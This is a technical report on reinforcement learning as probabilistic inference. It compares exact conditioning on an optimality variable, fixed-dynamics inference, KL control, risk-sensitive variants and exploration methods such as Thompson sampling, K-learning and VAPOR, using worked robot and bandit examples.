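Evidence can change any belief connected with it. If the robot's sensor reports an open door, the robot should revise its beliefs about the door, and perhaps about whether someone has just walked through it. So if O = 1 is evidence, an agent should use it to update every connected belief, including its beliefs about what the environment will do. This is easy with deterministic dynamics, because each action has only one possible outcome and O = 1 can't change its probability. When outcomes depend on chance, O = 1 can change their probabilities, so this requirement tests the evidence view.

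### A robot at a lift

A delivery robot has to get to the next floor. The ramp takes 3 minutes. The lift takes no time with probability 0.1 and 5 minutes otherwise. Each minute has a reward of −1, so the ramp gives −3 and the lift gives 0 or −5, with a mean of −4.5. The robot is given these odds, and it should take the ramp to minimize its average travel time.

We give each route a prior probability of 0.5, set α to 1, and condition on O = 1, treating the lift's arrival as another unknown.

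| Route and outcome | Prior | Likelihood of O = 1 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.50 | 0.0498 | 0.0249 | 0.319 |
| Lift comes at once | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.642 |
| Lift takes 5 minutes | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 0.0030 | 0.039 |

The two lift rows add up to 0.681, so the robot usually chooses the worse route. The lucky outcome accounts for 0.642 of that total, so the probability that the lift comes at once when the robot calls it has risen from 0.10 to 0.94. The average trip takes 1.15 minutes under the posterior, but a robot that follows this policy in a real building will take 4.02 minutes on average, a minute longer than if it always used the ramp.

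The posterior would be right about trips that had already passed an inspection. Take the imagined inspector who accepts a loss with probability exp(−loss), and let her review 10,000 trips for which someone tossed a coin between ramp and lift. She accepts about 249 of the 5,000 ramp trips. She accepts all 500 lift trips without a delay and about 30 of the 4,500 slow ones. So 68 per cent of the accepted trips used the lift, and on 94 per cent of those the lift came at once. Anyone who hears that an accepted trip used the lift should conclude that the robot was probably lucky. But our robot hasn't made its trip yet, and no inspector has accepted it. (Agents that imitate recorded successes can make a similar mistake, which *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) attributes to "luck" in the recorded trajectories.)

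### Where the optimism comes from

The backward messages show how this happens. When an action can lead to several states, its message averages over them:

$$\beta_t(s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)) \sum_{s_{t+1}} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \beta_{t+1}(s_{t+1}).$$

Taking logarithms gives the backup, the rule that computes an action's value from the values of the states that may follow:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \log E_{s_{t+1}}\big[\exp V(s_{t+1})\big].$$

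An ordinary backup uses the expected value of the next state. The exact backup exponentiates the values, averages them, and then takes the logarithm. Suppose calling the lift has reward 0 and leads to a state with value 0 with probability 0.1, or to one with value −5 with probability 0.9. The ordinary backup gives −4.5. The exact backup gives log(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0067), or −2.24, which is higher than the ramp's −3.

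Levine explains that one very good outcome can dominate such a backup even if other outcomes are likely and extremely bad. In the lift's average, the lucky outcome contributes 0.1 and the unlucky one only 0.006. If the slow lift took 500 minutes instead of 5, the unlucky outcome would contribute almost nothing, and the robot would still call the lift with probability 0.67.

The raised chance of luck comes from Bayes' rule, applied to the next state instead of the action:

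$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, O_{t:T} = 1) = \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \beta_{t+1}(s_{t+1})}{\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, \beta_{t+1}(s')}.$$

These posterior dynamics multiply each outcome's true probability by its message, which measures how well things would go from there, and rescale the results. The lucky outcome's probability becomes 0.1/0.106, or 0.94. The posterior dynamics equal the true dynamics only if each action has one possible outcome or all its possible outcomes have the same message.

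In exact conditioning, the temperature α controls both how randomly the agent acts and how strongly it favours risk. Lowering α brings the policy closer to ordinary control when the dynamics are deterministic, but makes the policy worse when outcomes depend on luck. At α = 0.1, exact conditioning values the lift as if it took 0.23 minutes, and the robot calls it on practically every trip. Raising α to 10 raises this value to 4.37 minutes, close to the true mean, but rewards then count for so little against the prior that the robot takes the ramp only 53 per cent of the time.

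### Letting only the policy change

Levine repairs the method by forbidding the inference to touch the dynamics. He looks for a distribution over trajectories, q, that comes as close as possible to the posterior while keeping the true starting probabilities and the true dynamics:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the policy π is free. The derivation begins with the log-probability that O = 1 at every step, and multiplies and divides by q inside the sum:

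$$\log p(O_{1:T} = 1) = \log \sum_{\tau} q(\tau)\, \frac{p(\tau, O_{1:T} = 1)}{q(\tau)} \;\geq\; \sum_{\tau} q(\tau) \log \frac{p(\tau, O_{1:T} = 1)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. (This is Jensen's inequality.) The starting probabilities and the dynamics appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the last fraction, so they cancel, leaving

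$$\log p(O_{1:T} = 1) \;\geq\; E_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) - \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{p(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big].$$

The right side is expected reward minus the policy's divergence from the action prior, the same objective as with deterministic dynamics, except that the expectation now covers chance outcomes at their true probabilities. Solving it backwards from the last step gives

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + E_{s_{t+1}}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

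while V is still the soft maximum over actions. The lift now has a value of −4.5, so its weight is exp(−4.5), or 0.011, against 0.050 for the ramp. The robot calls the lift with probability 0.18, and its average trip takes 3.27 minutes.

This is fixed-dynamics inference. Levine presents it as structured variational inference, which replaces a difficult posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Engineers normally restrict the family because the exact posterior is too hard to compute, and they welcome any change that brings the approximation closer to it. But the lift's exact posterior takes only three rows of arithmetic, and the restriction improves the robot's decisions because it keeps the approximation from matching that posterior. The best fixed-dynamics policy gives a lower bound of −3.49 on log p(O = 1), whose true value is −2.55. Letting the dynamics vary too would close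 that gap and make the approximation exact, but it would lengthen the average trip from 3.27 to 4.02 minutes.

Levine admits that the repair is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the framework of graphical models. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the same step as converting the inference problem into a regularised control problem, one that penalises moving away from a reference policy.

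The repair also counts against the view that O = 1 is evidence, because the robot uses it to choose a route but learns nothing from it about the lift. This can't be defended by saying that the robot already knows the odds of the lift coming at once, since someone who knows that a coin is fair still learns something on hearing that it landed heads. If O = 1 were evidence about this trip, the robot would likewise learn something from it about whether the lift comes at once.

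The better reason for the restriction is that the robot can choose its route but not when the lift comes. Bayes' rule doesn't distinguish these unknowns, so the engineer has to add the distinction. On the preference view, she would add it anyway, because wanting a quick trip is a reason to take the ramp but not a reason to expect the lift to come soon.

### Two separate faults

Exact conditioning here makes the robot gamble, and it makes the model assign far too high a probability to the gamble succeeding. These faults have different causes, and replacing the exponential likelihood removes only one of them.

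Suppose the probability of O = 1 is the reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in the decision analysts' method. Adding 5 to each reward and dividing by 5 gives the ramp a success probability of 0.4. The lift gets 1 if it comes at once and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1. Conditioning on success now ranks the actions correctly, giving the lift a probability of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. This works because the rescaling is linear, so the average success probability depends only on the average reward. The exponential curves upwards, so a small chance of a very good outcome can outweigh a certain middling one.

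The false optimism remains, and in this case it is complete. A slow lift cannot count as a success, so if the robot took the lift and succeeded, the lift must have come at once. Conditioning on success therefore raises the probability that the lift came at once from 0.1 to 1.

An agent can also have the first fault without the second. Suppose a robot considers each action in turn, calculates the average of exp(r) using the true odds, and picks the action with the higher average. It always calls the lift, because the average is 0.106 for the lift and 0.050 for the other action, even though it correctly expects to wait nine times out of ten.

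| Method | Probability of calling the lift | Probability that the lift, once called, comes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning, exponential likelihood | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Exact conditioning, rescaled reward | 0.20 | 1 |
| Highest average of exp(r), no conditioning on O | 1 | 0.10 |
| Fixed-dynamics inference | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The exponential causes the risk-seeking, and conditioning causes the false belief about the lift. Fixed-dynamics inference removes both because it averages the rewards before exponentiating them and keeps the true odds.

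The false belief does no harm to a planner that only picks the most probable action, as Shachter and Peot's does. It matters if another part of the program uses the posterior for another purpose. For example, if the robot tells a customer when to expect a parcel, it should use the true odds of the lift. If it used the posterior, it would promise a delivery time that it would usually miss.

### When an agent can pay for better luck

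For some control problems, the exact posterior is the right answer. Levine points towards them when he explains what has gone wrong: exact conditioning treats the agent as able to control the dynamics as well as its own actions, at a price for each departure from the true dynamics. An identity makes the price explicit. If p is the true distribution of the next state and p′ the distribution in the posterior dynamics, then

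$$\log E_{p}[\exp V] = E_{p'}[V] - D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p),$$

and no other distribution in place of p′ makes the right side larger. The exact backup is therefore the value of a state after the agent has bought the best luck it can afford, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the price.

Suppose the robot can buy luck by paying the building's control system to send the lift down early. The price of raising the chance of no delay from 0.1 is the divergence between the old and new distributions. The best chance to buy is 0.94, which leaves an expected delay of 0.29 minutes and costs the equivalent of 1.96 minutes, for a total of 2.24. A chance of 0.99 would cut the expected delay to 0.05 minutes, but the total would be 2.27. At 2.24 minutes, the lift is better than the ramp, which takes 3. If the robot also pays the divergence for departing from an even choice of routes, its best policy is to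 call the lift with probability 0.68, the same probability as in the posterior.

Researchers call this class of problems KL control. Todorov identified it, and Kappen and colleagues solved it without an optimality variable. The number 0.94 is now the chance that the robot will bring about, so it is closer to an intention than to a belief about how the lift normally behaves.

The assumption can be realistic when a system's controls push it in the same way as its noise does. Blumenthal and colleagues explain that for a system that drifts and diffuses, the divergence between its controlled and uncontrolled paths equals a cost that grows with the square of the control. Suppose a boat drifts on choppy water, and its position after a minute has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Its motor can shift the mean u metres east at a cost of u²/2, which is the divergence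 between the shifted and unshifted distributions. Each metre east adds 1 to the reward. The best push maximises u − u²/2, so u is 1. Multiplying the original distribution by the exponential of the reward also moves its mean from 0 to 1 without changing its spread, so the posterior describes how the boat will move under the best control.

A boat without a motor has the same uncontrolled distribution as a boat with one. If the reward is also the same, conditioning on O = 1 gives both boats the same posterior, even though the one without a motor will still drift around 0. As *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* notes, work on such problems often assumes that the controller can choose the distribution of the next state freely, which is not true in general.

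### Planning as its own type of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues trace the trouble to the kind of inference that researchers choose. They start from the value of the best policy when rewards combine exponentially:

$$F = \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\pi} \log E_{\pi}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_t r_t\Big)\Big].$$

The number λ is positive and plays the part of 1/α. They prove that F is the solution of a variational problem, in which one searches over distributions q of states and actions for the highest sum of two terms. One term measures how well q fits the rewards and the dynamics, and every type of inference shares it. The other is an entropy. For planning it is

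$$\mathcal{H}(s_1) + \sum_t \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Marginal inference, the ordinary kind that computes a full posterior, uses H(s_{t+1}, a_t | s_t) in the sum instead. This equals planning's term plus H(a_t | s_t), the entropy of the action given the state, so marginal inference, unlike planning, rewards a policy for being random.

They compare planning with three common types, whose values for the lift at λ = 1 are as follows. (They leave out the action prior, which would lower the marginal value by log 2.)

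| Type of inference | What it computes | Value for the lift example |
|---|---|---|
| MAP (maximum a posteriori) | The single most probable combination of actions and outcomes | −2.30 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over outcomes | −2.24 |
| Planning | The best policy, averaging over outcomes | −2.24 |
| Marginal | The sum over all actions and outcomes | −1.86 |

The values always come in this order, though some can be equal. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that marginal MAP should be at least as good for planning as the other common types of inference, since its value is the closest lower bound on planning's value. However, marginal MAP is very hard to compute. With deterministic dynamics, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value.

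Marginal MAP undervalues situations in which an agent has to react to what happens. Suppose a landing has two lifts, one of which opens at random, and the robot must enter the open one. A robot that looks first always gets in, but one that fixes its actions in advance has only a 50 per cent chance. Marginal MAP can represent only actions fixed in advance, so it wrongly ranks a staircase that works 60 per cent of the time above the lifts. Planning inference gives the landing its correct value of 100 per cent.

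Planning inference does not remove risk-seeking. At λ = 1, all four types favour the lift over the ramp, and planning inference calls the lift every time because its policy has no entropy bonus to keep it random. It switches to the ramp only when λ falls below about 0.7. As λ approaches zero, the objective becomes ordinary expected reward and the problem becomes a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its advantage over exact conditioning is that λ controls only sensitivity to risk, so an engineer can make the planner risk-neutral without also making its actions random.

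Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the idea with an approximate algorithm for problems whose states have many parts. Pure planning makes the update rules nearly break down, so they added a little marginal inference, which amounts to a small entropy bonus. Nuijten and Lukashchuk also found that using planning's correction in this form makes the optimisation degenerate.

The first experiment used 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the last step. When the dynamics were highly random, the approximate planner beat every other type of inference, including exact versions, both at estimating the best achievable value and at choosing the next action. When the dynamics were almost deterministic, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better. But an all-or-nothing reward can't reveal the risk-seeking that comes from the exponential, because with only two possible rewards,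 any increasing likelihood ranks policies by their chance of success.

In a second problem, the agent could reduce its need to react by giving up reward. The planner kept the need to react at its maximum and earned a reward of 1. An idealised version of SOGBOFA, a strong planner based on marginal MAP, avoided having to react and earned only 0.33, even though it replanned at every step.

The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. Four domains scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (completely random), and the planner was competitive with the best earlier methods on them. It had a clear advantage over SOGBOFA on the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, which averaged 0.18 and 0.23. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues set λ close to zero for these problems, so the results come from a nearly risk-neutral planner.

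Later tests gave mixed results. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* compares marginal inference with a version that includes planning's entropy correction. In one grid task, an agent with a narrow view has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Marginal inference succeeded in 4 of 100 episodes and the corrected version in 89. The difficulty is mainly in getting through a long task, so the result is better evidence about coordinating many steps than about luck.

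In a maze with random moves, the correction lowered the average reward. The agent could retreat to a safe place for a reward of 0.33, or try for one of two goals, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1. A cue showed which goal was which, but the agent never visited it under either method. Over 200 episodes, the agent always retreated under marginal inference and received 0.33. Under the corrected version, it retreated in 64 per cent of episodes, reached the right goal in 17 per cent, and averaged 0.18.

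Risk-seeking may explain part of this. Guessing between the two goals pays 0 on average, which is less than the 0.33 from retreating. But the logarithm of the average exponential of 1 and −1 is 0.43, so a planner that uses these rewards with λ = 1 should prefer to guess. The paper says the entropy correction essentially makes the procedure maximise expected reward. By the theorem of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, that is true only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

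### Choosing an attitude to risk

*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* makes risk an explicit setting. Fixed-dynamics inference looks for the policy whose trajectories are closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes it, with a parameter that the paper writes as 1 + η. If C is the total cost of a trajectory plus the log-probabilities of its actions under the policy, the closest policy minimises

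$$\frac{1}{\eta} \log E_{\pi}[\exp(\eta\, C)].$$

For small η, this is approximately the mean of C plus η/2 times its variance, so a positive η penalises variation and a negative η rewards it. In the lift example, each value of η turns the lift's uncertain delay into a single equivalent delay, which the robot compares with the ramp's 3 minutes.

| η | Equivalent delay of the lift, in minutes | Probability of calling the lift |
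|---|---|---|
| Approaching −1 | 2.24 | 0.68 |
| −0.5 | 3.50 | 0.38 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.13 |

The policy approaches the one from exact conditioning as η approaches −1, and the one from fixed-dynamics inference as η approaches 0. This clarifies that exact conditioning optimises a risk-seeking objective with a bonus for randomness when outcomes depend on chance. For large values of η, the robot treats the lift as if it always took 5 minutes and calls it with probability 0.12.

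With deterministic dynamics, every η gives the same policy. The agent's own random choices still make its trajectories vary, but under the best policy this variation doesn't affect its attitude to risk.

Cautious policies tend to be robust when the model is slightly wrong, and risk-seeking ones can help an agent explore. But the freedom to choose between them is awkward for the evidence view. All the policies in the table come from the same model and the same "observation", and the engineer chooses between them by deciding how much risk she will accept. If a sensor had reported O = 1, she could still choose an approximation to the posterior, but her taste for risk would not affect which approximation was the most accurate.

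In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) infers the policy itself, a complete rule that assigns one action to each state, and weights each policy by the exponential of its expected total reward. The method averages over chance outcomes at their true probabilities before it computes the weight, so it never has to infer them. Tolpin says that this avoids "fictitious observations". In the lift example, there are two such policies. The one that calls the lift has weight exp(−4.5) and the other has weight exp(−3), so the robot calls the lift with probability 0.18, as in fixed-dynamics inference.

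The two methods differ when an agent can return to the same state. In one of Tolpin's examples, an agent can finish at once for a reward of 1, or make a move that earns nothing and returns it to the start half the time. Inference over policies finishes at once with probability 0.73. The entropy-regularised method, which is fixed-dynamics inference in this setting, does so with probability 0.55, because each return gives the agent another random choice and so another entropy bonus. Fixing the dynamics keeps the agent's beliefs about luck accurate, but the method still rewards the agent for choosing randomly.

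The computation can also reintroduce the effect of luck. Tolpin's algorithm simulates ten runs at a time, each with its own policy, and favours those that earn more reward. He tested it on a slippery grid where half of all moves went astray, with a swamp worth −5 next to a goal worth 5. The safer route began with a step away from the swamp. The agent mostly took that step when all the runs shared the same random outcomes, so that an action taken on a given visit to a state had the same result in every run. When the random outcomes were separate for each run, the agent frequently took the short route past the swamp. A run that took this route and happened not to slip earned a high reward, so the algorithm favoured its policy even though the run had succeeded by luck.

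## Whether the posterior measures the agent's own uncertainty

The robot at the lift knew the odds and the length of each route, but agents that learn usually have to act before they know them. An agent unsure which action is best can hold a credence about it, say 0.5 that the ramp is the faster route. Conditioning on O = 1 also gives each action a probability, which is easy to read as the agent's credence that the action is best.

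### Two variables with one name

In the original two-action example, the agent knows both rewards, so its credence that the better action is best is 1. Conditioning on O = 1 gives that action a probability of only 0.731, but the remaining 0.269 doesn't reflect any uncertainty on the agent's part.

Whether an action is the best one in a given state is a fact about the environment. It is fixed before the agent acts, and the agent can learn it from data if it doesn't already know. No data can show whether O = 1, because nothing in the environment produces O. Brendan O'Donoghue, Ian Osband and Catalin Ionescu use the same letter for both variables in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. This report uses O only for the modelling device and describes the fact in words.

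### One unknown action

Their main example is a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent assigns each possibility a credence of 0.5. Every other action gives 0.999. So the agent has a credence of 0.5 that action 2 is best and 0.5 that action 1 is.

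Practical versions of control as inference estimate each action's reward and exponentiate the estimate. The expected reward of action 2 is 0, so with ten actions and a uniform action prior the weights are as follows.

| | Expected reward | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 148.4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The other eight together | 0.999 each | 21.725 | 1,181.4 |
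| Sum | | 25.443 | 1,330.8 |
| Probability of action 2 | | 0.039 | 0.0008 |

The agent thinks action 2 has a 50 per cent chance of being the best, yet chooses it 3.9 per cent of the time at α = 1 and less than 0.1 per cent at α = 0.2 (an inverse temperature of 5). It usually chooses one of eight actions that it knows are not the best.

The agent would learn everything it doesn't know by trying action 2 once. On average, it takes about 25 rounds to do so at α = 1 and about 1,331 at α = 0.2, compared with 10 if it chose completely at random. Lowering α here makes the agent less likely to find out what reward action 2 gives.

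The best rule is to try action 2 first, then keep taking whichever action turns out better. If action 2 gives a reward of +2, the agent loses nothing. If it gives −2, the agent gets 3 less in the first round than it would have from action 1. The expected regret is therefore 1.5. An agent that never tries action 2 has an expected regret of 0.5 per round, so trying it has lower expected regret if there are more than three rounds.

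*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* reports a regret of 1.5 for this Bayes-optimal rule, 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning. The regret of soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm that results from conditioning on O = 1, grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature. That temperature is so high that the agent chooses almost at random.

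### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses the agent's credences directly to choose a policy. Before each episode, the agent samples one possible environment according to its credences. It works out the best policy for that environment, follows it for the whole episode, and updates its credences on the rewards and states it observes. The probability that it follows a given policy is therefore its credence that this policy is best.

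In the bandit, the agent draws the good version of action 2 half the time and then tries the action. Otherwise it takes action 1, learns nothing and draws again. If the reward for action 2 is +2, the agent waits one round on average before trying it and so loses 1. If the reward is −2, the agent eventually tries it and loses 3. The average loss is 2, as reported, regardless of how many other actions there are.

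In this procedure, the agent conditions only on what it has observed, never on O = 1, and acts on an ordinary posterior about the environment.

### Averaging the exponential over what the agent doesn't know

K-learning keeps the exponential but applies it before averaging. For each action, the agent exponentiates each value the action might have and averages the results, weighted by its credences. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to these averages.

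At α = 1, the average for action 2 is 0.5 × exp(2) + 0.5 × exp(−2), or 3.76, whereas soft Q-learning uses exp(0) = 1. At α = 0.2, the average is 11,013. The total weight of the other nine actions is still 1,329.8, so the agent now tries action 2 with probability 11,013/12,343, or 0.89.

The average can also be converted back into a reward, called the K-value:

$$K(a) = \alpha \log E\big[\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)\big].$$

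Here Q(a) is the true value of the action and the expectation is over the agent's credences. At α = 0.2 the K-value of action 2 is 1.86, so the agent treats an action with an expected reward of 0 as if its expected reward were 1.86. O'Donoghue (2023) points out in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* that if the credences about a value are Gaussian, the K-value is the mean plus the variance divided by 2α. The variance term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent tries the action and its credences narrow.

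K-learning also chooses α, by minimizing an upper bound on the expected reward of the best action. For any α, the bound is α times the logarithm of the summed weights. In the bandit, the best action's expected reward is 1.5. With ten actions, the bound is lowest when α is very close to 0.2, where it equals 1.88. Once the agent has tried action 2, nothing is uncertain, so the best α is 0 and the agent takes the better action every time.

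In problems with many steps, K-learning adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits grows, then computes soft values backwards from the last step. This calculation takes the ordinary average over chance outcomes, so the agent seeks risk only where it lacks knowledge. O'Donoghue (2018), who introduced the method in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, explains the difference between chance and lack of knowledge with a biased coin. Someone who keeps tossing it becomes more certain of the probability of heads, but each toss remains as random as before.

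If the lift has a known 0.1 chance of arriving immediately on each call, taking it is on average 1.5 minutes slower than the ramp. Suppose instead that the lift either always comes at once or always takes 5 minutes, and the robot's credence in the fast version is 0.1. For a single trip, the expected loss is the same. Over 100 trips, though, the robot can learn from one call which lift it has. With probability 0.9 that call takes 2 minutes longer than the ramp, and with probability 0.1 the robot saves 3 minutes on every trip, so trying the lift once saves about 28 minutes on average.

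For one trip, exact conditioning and fixed-dynamics inference each give the same policy in both cases, because neither calculation depends on whether the robot could learn anything. An engineer who uses K-learning has to decide which unknowns to average inside the exponential, because some of them will go away with experience.

In the bandit, K-learning's policy equals the one from exact conditioning on O = 1 if the unknown reward is inferred along with the action. But exact conditioning would also change the agent's beliefs about the reward. At α = 0.2, it raises the agent's credence that action 2 has a reward of +2 from 0.5 to 0.95 before the agent has tried anything. A K-learning agent keeps that credence at 0.5 until it sees a reward, because it uses the exponential to choose an action and doesn't treat O = 1 as evidence about the environment.

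### Exploration over many steps

Poor exploration hurts performance much more in the DeepSea problem. An agent starts in the top left cell of a square grid and falls one row at each step, moving one column left or right. Moving right gives a small negative reward, and moving left gives zero reward. The only positive reward is in the bottom right cell, which the agent reaches only by going right every time. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random reaches that cell in about one episode in a million.

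In the 2020 tests, learning time grew slowly with grid size for Thompson sampling and K-learning, but much faster for soft Q-learning. The pattern held when small neural networks replaced the tables of values. On a wider set of test problems, soft Q-learning did markedly worse on the tasks that needed exploration. It also did worse on some basic tasks. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* attributes this to a temperature tuned for DeepSea, which made too many actions random.

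The paper concedes that algorithms from the inference framework can work extremely well when exploration is not the bottleneck, and that they are easy to implement and combine with neural networks. It also accepts the notation view, that their "probabilities" can serve as dummy variables in a calculation without being interpreted as the probability of being optimal. It criticizes readers who take the words "optimality" and "posterior" literally and conclude that the agent has accounted for its own uncertainty.

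### Whether the best policy gets there

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows that even correct credences about single actions can lead to bad exploration. In a version of its example, a robot passes ten exits along a corridor. At each exit, it can leave with zero reward or continue with a tiny penalty. The reward at the far end is +1 or −1, and the robot gives each equal credence.

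If the reward is +1, going on is best at every exit, and if it is −1, leaving at the first exit is best. So at every exit the robot's credence that going on is best is 0.5. If it samples its action independently from this credence at each exit, it reaches the end in one episode out of 1,024. It often passes several exits and then leaves, which isn't best under either reward.

Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore ask for the probability that the best policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. At the first exit, the probability of going on is still 0.5. But the best policy reaches the second exit only if the reward is +1, so the robot always goes on from there and needs two episodes on average to reach the end. Thompson sampling does equally well because it keeps one sampled environment for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its probability of reaching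 each state and taking each action, averaged over samples, exactly matches that of the best policy.

Computing the probability directly is usually too hard, so they approximate it with a method called VAPOR. Let λ(s, a) be the probability that a policy reaches state s and takes action a. When the dynamics are known, VAPOR looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\Big[\bar r(s,a) + \sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log \lambda(s,a)}\Big],$$

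where r̄ is the expected reward and σ measures how uncertain the agent is about it. The second term comes from an upper bound on how good the reward could be, given that the best policy collects it. It is larger when the agent is less certain, and it vanishes for rewards that the agent knows. (With several steps, the sum also runs over time.) For unknown dynamics, the method adds uncertainty to the rewards and plans with the average dynamics.

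In the bandit, σ is 2 for action 2 and 0 for the rest, and the maximum can be worked out by hand.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | The other eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that it is best | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditioning on O = 1, α = 1 | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.854 |
| Conditioning on O = 1, α = 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.001 | 0.888 |
| K-learning, α = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.892 | 0.096 |
| VAPOR | 0.560 | 0.440 | 0 |

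VAPOR's probabilities are close to the agent's credences, and they don't change with the number of actions that have a reward of 0.999. K-learning explores well, and its policy depends on the agent's uncertainty, but the policy doesn't measure that uncertainty, since almost 10 per cent of its choices are actions that cannot be the best.

In DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster on large grids than both Thompson sampling and K-learning. Tarbouriech and colleagues also built a simplified version for neural networks and tested it on 57 Atari games. It reached the best score of an otherwise identical agent in about half as many frames, and the best score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many. The second comparison is more informative here because conditioning on O = 1 provides a fixed entropy bonus.

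Other work repairs the optimality variable itself. *EUBRL* (2025) splits it into two cases, so that uncertainty guides the choice when the agent is uncertain and the estimated reward guides it when the agent is certain. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, K-learning and VAPOR guarantee that regret, averaged over the agent's prior, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and EUBRL has a guarantee that holds with high probability in every environment of the type studied. Control as inference has no such guarantee without an added exploration term.

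How quickly the added term shrinks also matters. After 100 times as many visits, the error in an estimated value is typically a tenth as large, while the information that another visit provides about the dynamics is a hundredth as large. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves that a bonus with a fixed weight that shrinks as fast as the information can lead an agent to abandon the best action permanently. K-learning's bonus would also shrink in inverse proportion to the number of visits if α were fixed. But the bonus is divided by α, which the method lowers as data accumulate, so it shrinks more slowly.

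### Replacing the exponential with a sigmoid

*Not all uncertainty is alike* applies the optimality variable to a bandit whose payoffs drift over time and are observed with random noise. Drift and noise both make the agent less certain of a payoff, but the agent should respond to them differently. Trying an option again reveals something new if its payoff has drifted, but reveals little if the observation is very noisy. The paper proves that, for a single option, the value of exploring never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases.

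To get a usable rule, the method sets the probability of O = 1 to a logistic function of reward, conditions on O = 1 at all future steps, and computes how far this raises the expected payoff of each option. The agent chooses the option with the highest result. Its actual beliefs about the payoffs still come only from observed rewards.

The sigmoid can take noise into account because noise flattens it. If an option's true payoff is 5 and the noise has variance 9, the probability that O = 1 at the first step is about 0.91, compared with 0.09 for a payoff of −5. With a noise variance of 900, these become 0.57 and 0.43, so O = 1 hardly distinguishes the payoffs. Under the exponential, averaging over noise of variance s gives

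$$E[\exp(r) \mid x] = \exp(x + s/2),$$

where x is the true payoff. The factor exp(s/2) is the same for every x and cancels when Bayes' rule normalises the result. A payoff of 5 is therefore favoured over −5 by exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, however noisy the observations are.

The tests used four options over 200 steps, with 1,000 runs for each rule. The upper confidence bound rule in the table adds two standard deviations to each option's expected payoff and picks the option with the highest total.

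| Rule | Regret when drift and noise both vary | Regret when only noise varies | Regret when only drift varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| Upper confidence bound | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| O with an exponential | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |
| O with a sigmoid | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

With two options, the optimal policy can be computed, and the sigmoid rule was statistically indistinguishable from it in all six configurations tested. In every setting, the exponential rule did worse than never exploring. *Not all uncertainty is alike* says this is because noise cancels out of the bonus and drift doesn't shorten the time over which the agent expects its knowledge to be useful.

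Those reasons explain only part of the failure. The upper confidence bound also ignores the difference between drift and noise, yet its regret is less than a third as large in the first setting. The size of the exponential's bonus probably matters more. The bonus equals the variance of the predicted payoff divided by 1 − γ, or 20 times that variance at the discount factor of 0.95. For an option with drift variance 4 and noise variance 25 that the agent tries at every step, the variance settles at about 12.2. The bonus is then about 244, compared with 7 under the upper confidence bound, so the agent mostly picks the option it is least sure of.

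A temperature α would reduce this bonus, since dividing rewards by α also divides the bonus by α, but the test used the exponential without one. K-learning, which also uses an exponential, adjusts α and explores well. The 2026 result is therefore good evidence against this exponential rule and against treating noise and drift alike, but weaker evidence against exponentials in general.

In the middle column, Thompson sampling does worse than never exploring. It acts on correct credences about the current payoffs but doesn't account for how little it will learn from a noisy option. Even a posterior that accurately measures the agent's uncertainty doesn't determine how much to explore.

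### The defence from known dynamics

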